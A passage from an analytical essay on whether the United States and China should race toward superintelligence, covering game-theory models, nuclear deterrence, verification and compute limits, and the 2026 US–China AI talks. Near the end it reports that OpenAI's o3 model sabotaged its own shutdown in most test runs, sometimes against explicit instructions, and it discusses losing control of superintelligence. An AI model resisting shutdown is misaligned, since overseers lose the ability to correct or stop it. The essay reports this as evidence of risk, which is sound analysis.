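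The two papers therefore conflict less than the RAND title suggests. Abraham and colleagues leave open which game the United States and China are in, while Katzke and Futerman argue that the shared harm is large enough to make the game a trust dilemma. The papers differ on what restraint means. In the RAND model a cautious country still builds AGI, but more slowly, while Katzke and Futerman want nobody to build superintelligence.

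Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If a cautious pace benefits them more in the meantime, they can remain cautious even when the prize for winning outweighs the danger, as long as AGI seems far off. This favours reaching an agreement early, since the temptation to accelerate grows as AGI gets closer.

### Whether a lead would make racing safer

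Both of these models treat the two countries as equals, but Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a large American lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, each of which decides whether to race or pause. Its game theory also draws on Jervis, not Glaser. In the model, a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys.

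The result depends mainly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing and technological uncertainty is low, the paper's formulas imply that both race when losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma, and above that range each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can then be confident that sprinting would win.

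A large lead partly favours Aschenbrenner's argument, because the leader can pause and probably still win. But the laggard may see skipping precautions as its only chance of winning, and so race while the leader is being careful. An American lead could therefore make China's programme more reckless.

Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited for now, but they think fear of losing control of AI is growing and will create more. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments then set up. Much of this evidence dates from before Washington began to talk about winning the AI race, and very little of it shows what China's leaders think.

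Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan needs too much to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence first without provoking an attack, and then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could judge the balance of power differently and each go to war expecting to win.

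A leading state could keep developing advanced AI but try to calm its rivals by promising not to use its advantage to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. An aggressive government would make the same promise to avoid an attack, so the promise is reassuring only if the United States would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from domination, and that gain could be enormous.

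A sincere government may also give way to an aggressive one, as Jervis warned. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from domination. If domination would be five times as harmful as war, the rival will accept at most a 20% chance. A real rival would be less certain that superintelligence could bring domination, so it might need less reassurance than the model implies.

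### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case for racing is weaker if China is not trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is trying to do so. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies tied to the United States. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

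Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute used his announcement to argue that a unilateral American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. The plan is Alibaba's rather than the government's, but private companies are doing most of the racing in the United States too. And because Beijing's internal debates are closed, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out, outsiders have to infer its aims from public statements and rule changes, which might not reveal a secret programme.

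If China is concentrating on everyday uses of AI, its reason for doing so also matters. A preference for those uses would be evidence about its leaders' motives, but if they are short of advanced chips, the focus is little evidence of what they would do with more. Gorbachev's troop cuts were similarly hard to interpret because they could have reflected either his motives or a lack of resources.

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. They suggest that the United States signal a wish to cooperate by sharing its research on AI safety, much as it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. By Glaser's standard this would be a weak signal, because even a hostile United States would not want China to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing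 the research could still make an accident less likely, whatever China concluded about American motives.

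## Whether AI meets the conditions for rational restraint

Glaser's theory favours restraint when defence is easier than attack, when each side could detect cheating in time, and when each has some reason to think the other wants security. The case for restraint on AI depends heavily on whether AI would let one nuclear power attack another without suffering retaliation. If it would not, a country that lost the race could still protect itself, and the main reason for racing would disappear.

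### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear deterrents would survive superintelligence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that a country could escape retaliation only by destroying nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or by building a near-perfect defence against them. He doubts that even superintelligence would make either possible.

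A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan against the real target. If, for illustration, the rival had 200 weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 13%. A 90% chance of destroying them all would require about a 99.95% chance against each weapon. The rival could make that harder with cheap decoys.

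This arithmetic assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable all of them at once, which makes it a more plausible way for AI to defeat a deterrent. Fearon replies that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He adds that states can cut command systems off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. But he was writing before April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. That is a reason to take cyberattack more seriously, although flaws in ordinary software are weak evidence about isolated military systems.

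Missile defence has a different weakness because warheads can be delivered by other means. A state that feared that its rival would build a perfect missile defence could use undersea drones or smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty contributed to that decision. He also reports a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could move missile submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai if AI made them easy to find at sea.

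Many of these countermeasures would take years, while the case for racing assumes a very sudden jump in capability. Fearon partly answers this by arguing that new weapons also take time, because even a brilliant design requires factories and trained forces. This is convincing for weapons that need a lot of hardware, but less so for cyberattack. Fearon also accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could create new dangers. A government that hid bombs in a rival's cities, for example, would restore its deterrent but terrify the rival.

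Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. However, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, which Glaser already treats as the exception in his account of US–China security.

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him, and Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that decisions to attack depend on what leaders expect AI to do. Chinese leaders who believed American predictions of total dominance might strike data centres to prevent something that was never possible. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

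Large, well-protected nuclear forces seem more likely than not to survive the arrival of superintelligence. That would put the United States and China in the part of Glaser's table where defence is easier and misjudging a rival does less harm. But nobody can be confident that these forces would survive, and the case for racing appeals most to people who think even a small chance of losing the deterrent is too much.

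### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

States can agree to limit a weapon only if they can tell whether the other side is complying. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. If the technology is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, that access exposes more secrets. Arms control is therefore easiest when the military use is easy to distinguish and the technology is confined to a few areas.

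Katzke and Futerman use this theory to argue that a ban on superintelligence could work, though they accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the economy cannot depend on a system that does not yet exist. States could also keep the computers that train frontier AI separate from those that run military AI, so inspectors would learn little about the armed forces.

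Vaynman and Volpe reach a much gloomier conclusion from their own theory. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI, including AGI, in a "dead zone" for arms control. To verify limits on an advanced AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

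The disagreement is partly about what a treaty would limit. Katzke and Futerman want to stop one kind of project, while Vaynman and Volpe are thinking about a technology that countries already use everywhere. But a very large data centre is not proof of a superintelligence project, because private companies build such centres to train and run commercial models, and a superintelligence might be the next of those models. A treaty could limit all large training runs, whatever their purpose, but it would then restrict a major industry. The project would no longer be separate from the economy, which Katzke and Futerman's argument requires it to be.

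Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were deployed in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened silos and kept their space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Similar choices might help with AI-guided weapons, but they would do very little to stop a company from building a superintelligence for civilian use, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave out the watermark.

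### Limits on computing power

Because software is easy to hide, most proposals for verifying a ban rely on counting chips and finding data centres. This works less well if developers keep needing less computing power to reach the same capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power the models took to train.

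A fixed limit therefore gets weaker every year. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model to a third of the previous year's amount each year. To keep stopping the same model, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years and to less than 4 × 10²⁴ after three. Each lower limit would catch more harmless projects and require inspectors to find smaller sites. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that substantial algorithmic improvements could make control harder. On Kaplan's evidence, this is already a serious problem for their proposal.

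Computing limits would still have some use. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas. A cap on a country's total supply of advanced chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of large models. But it would also cost the economy much more than a cap on a few enormous training runs.

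Another possibility is to limit capability directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies do this using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that this one leaves out the later stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Better measures may be hard to find, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

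Inspectors could look at how companies work as well as what their models can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The paper also describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

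An early attempt shows how hard this will be between rivals. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. So an inspector can learn a lot without making the evidence public, but only if the other side trusts the inspector. If an American company will not publish such evidence, neither government is likely to show similar evidence to the other's officials.

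### Promising not to use an advantage

If states cannot verify limits on AI development, they might still try to reassure each other about how they will use AI, which is what Patell and Guest mean by restraint. But most of Glaser's examples concern states that give up a capability, and a state's promise not to use a capability it keeps is harder to believe.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons for this. The "power shift" problem is that a promise has to hold after AI has transformed the balance of power. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is Jervis's worry about successors, but worse, because the prospect of dominance might tempt even the leaders who made the promise.

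They also show that a government cannot prove its good intentions just by spending money. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 for a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because the gesture would prevent the war and let it dominate later. An aggressive government will therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture.

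A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better. In this example, a penalty above 50 would stop even an aggressive government, and the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. They admit that the United States might take the chips back by force if it were powerful enough.

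Another idea is to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure that no secret systems lacked the safeguards. More modest steps, such as giving Congress more say over the use of force, are practical now but offer much less reassurance.

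Uncertainty about whether AI will make domination possible makes the task easier. The rival in the earlier example would tolerate at most a 20% chance of being dominated. If it knew that the United States would gain the power to dominate it, and saw a 40% chance that an American government would use that power, it would attack. But if it sees only a 50% chance that such power is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States will get it if it is, the same 40% estimate implies an overall danger of 10%, and the rival has no reason to attack. A modest improvement in its view of American motives could therefore matter a great deal. However, this uncertainty may shrink as AI improves, so promises that are enough now might not be enough later.

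### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China contacts of 2026 give only a little evidence about motives. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's official list of results, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), begins with a commitment to a relationship of "strategic stability".

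The best-known result of the November meeting in Shenzhen was a spoken agreement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and Washington was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

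Neither an AI incident channel nor a commitment to human control of weapons is a costly signal. Even a government bent on domination would want a way to prevent an AI accident from starting a war, and would want its own officers to control its weapons. The commitments also don't limit what either country can build. The incident channel could become more informative if one government used it to report an accident that it would rather have hidden.

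Xi has publicly sounded more willing than Trump to limit AI. He called for AI safeguards in September and for safety cooperation in November, while Trump resisted both times, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This is weak evidence that China wants only security, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. An offer to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres would be stronger evidence.

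### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that an agreement would be worse than useless. They expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. The risk of cheating is a good reason to refuse an agreement that relies on trust, but not to refuse every agreement, since racing is dangerous too. Still, they are right that cheating is a greater danger to the United States than to China. Journalists and whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a secret American project than a Chinese one, so the United States would need stronger inspections than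 China would.

They also argue that China wants limits because it is behind. But a limit that both sides obeyed would preserve the American lead, since China could not catch up. A limit would help China overtake the United States only if China cheated or the terms restricted the United States more. So this argument mostly depends on the one about cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg object to verification on the grounds that the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would have nothing to count. They disclose that Claude largely wrote this part of the article. Instead of relying on verification, they would use export controls to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Yet if the United States and its allies can control those supplies well enough to hold China back, they could use the same control to help enforce a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg's own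 examples of smuggled servers and remote access to American chips suggest that this control is leaky, which is as much a problem for their policy as for a treaty.

They also warn that agreements can spread the technology they are meant to contain. Under the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology, and some of it helped weapons programmes. This is a good argument against sharing advanced AI in return for promises, but a treaty could limit training runs without requiring either country to share technology.

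These points rest on a judgement about China's motives. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants to remake the world order and is planning to invade Taiwan. They also think arms control cannot work between states with such opposed goals. Glaser would agree that a state facing a greedy rival should build more arms when attack is easy. But a government can want Taiwan badly and still prefer a limit on superintelligence to a race it might lose.

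Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible", but this fits badly with some of their evidence. They describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI is starting to protect itself. If so, moving quickly carries a risk that better export controls would not remove.

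### The risk of losing control

In Glaser's theory, an arms buildup can waste money, frighten a rival or provoke a war, but the weapons do not turn against their owner. A superintelligence might turn against its owner, and it might also harm the rival.

The risk of losing control of AI can make restraint rational even for a state that values victory highly. In the worked example about racing, an agreement that both sides kept was worth 10. A state that valued pulling ahead at 30 would get 11.8 from racing, so it would race. If racing might also end in a loss of control, and the state considered that as bad as falling behind, which was worth 0, the agreement would be better once the chance of losing control was just over 15%. If losing control were much worse than falling behind, say −50, a chance of about 3% would be enough. These figures assume that the agreement itself carries no risk of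 losing control, but one that only slowed development would still carry some.

The danger of losing control can also push a government to race if it expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. The pressure is stronger if the government thinks its own engineers are more careful. Fear of losing control therefore encourages restraint most when each side expects the other to hold back too.

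A greedy government has no more use for an AI it cannot control than a peaceful one does, so both have reason to accept limits. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but each side learns less from it about the other's motives. The agreement would be in danger as soon as either government believed it had learned to control superintelligence, because a greedy state would then have much less reason to hold back.
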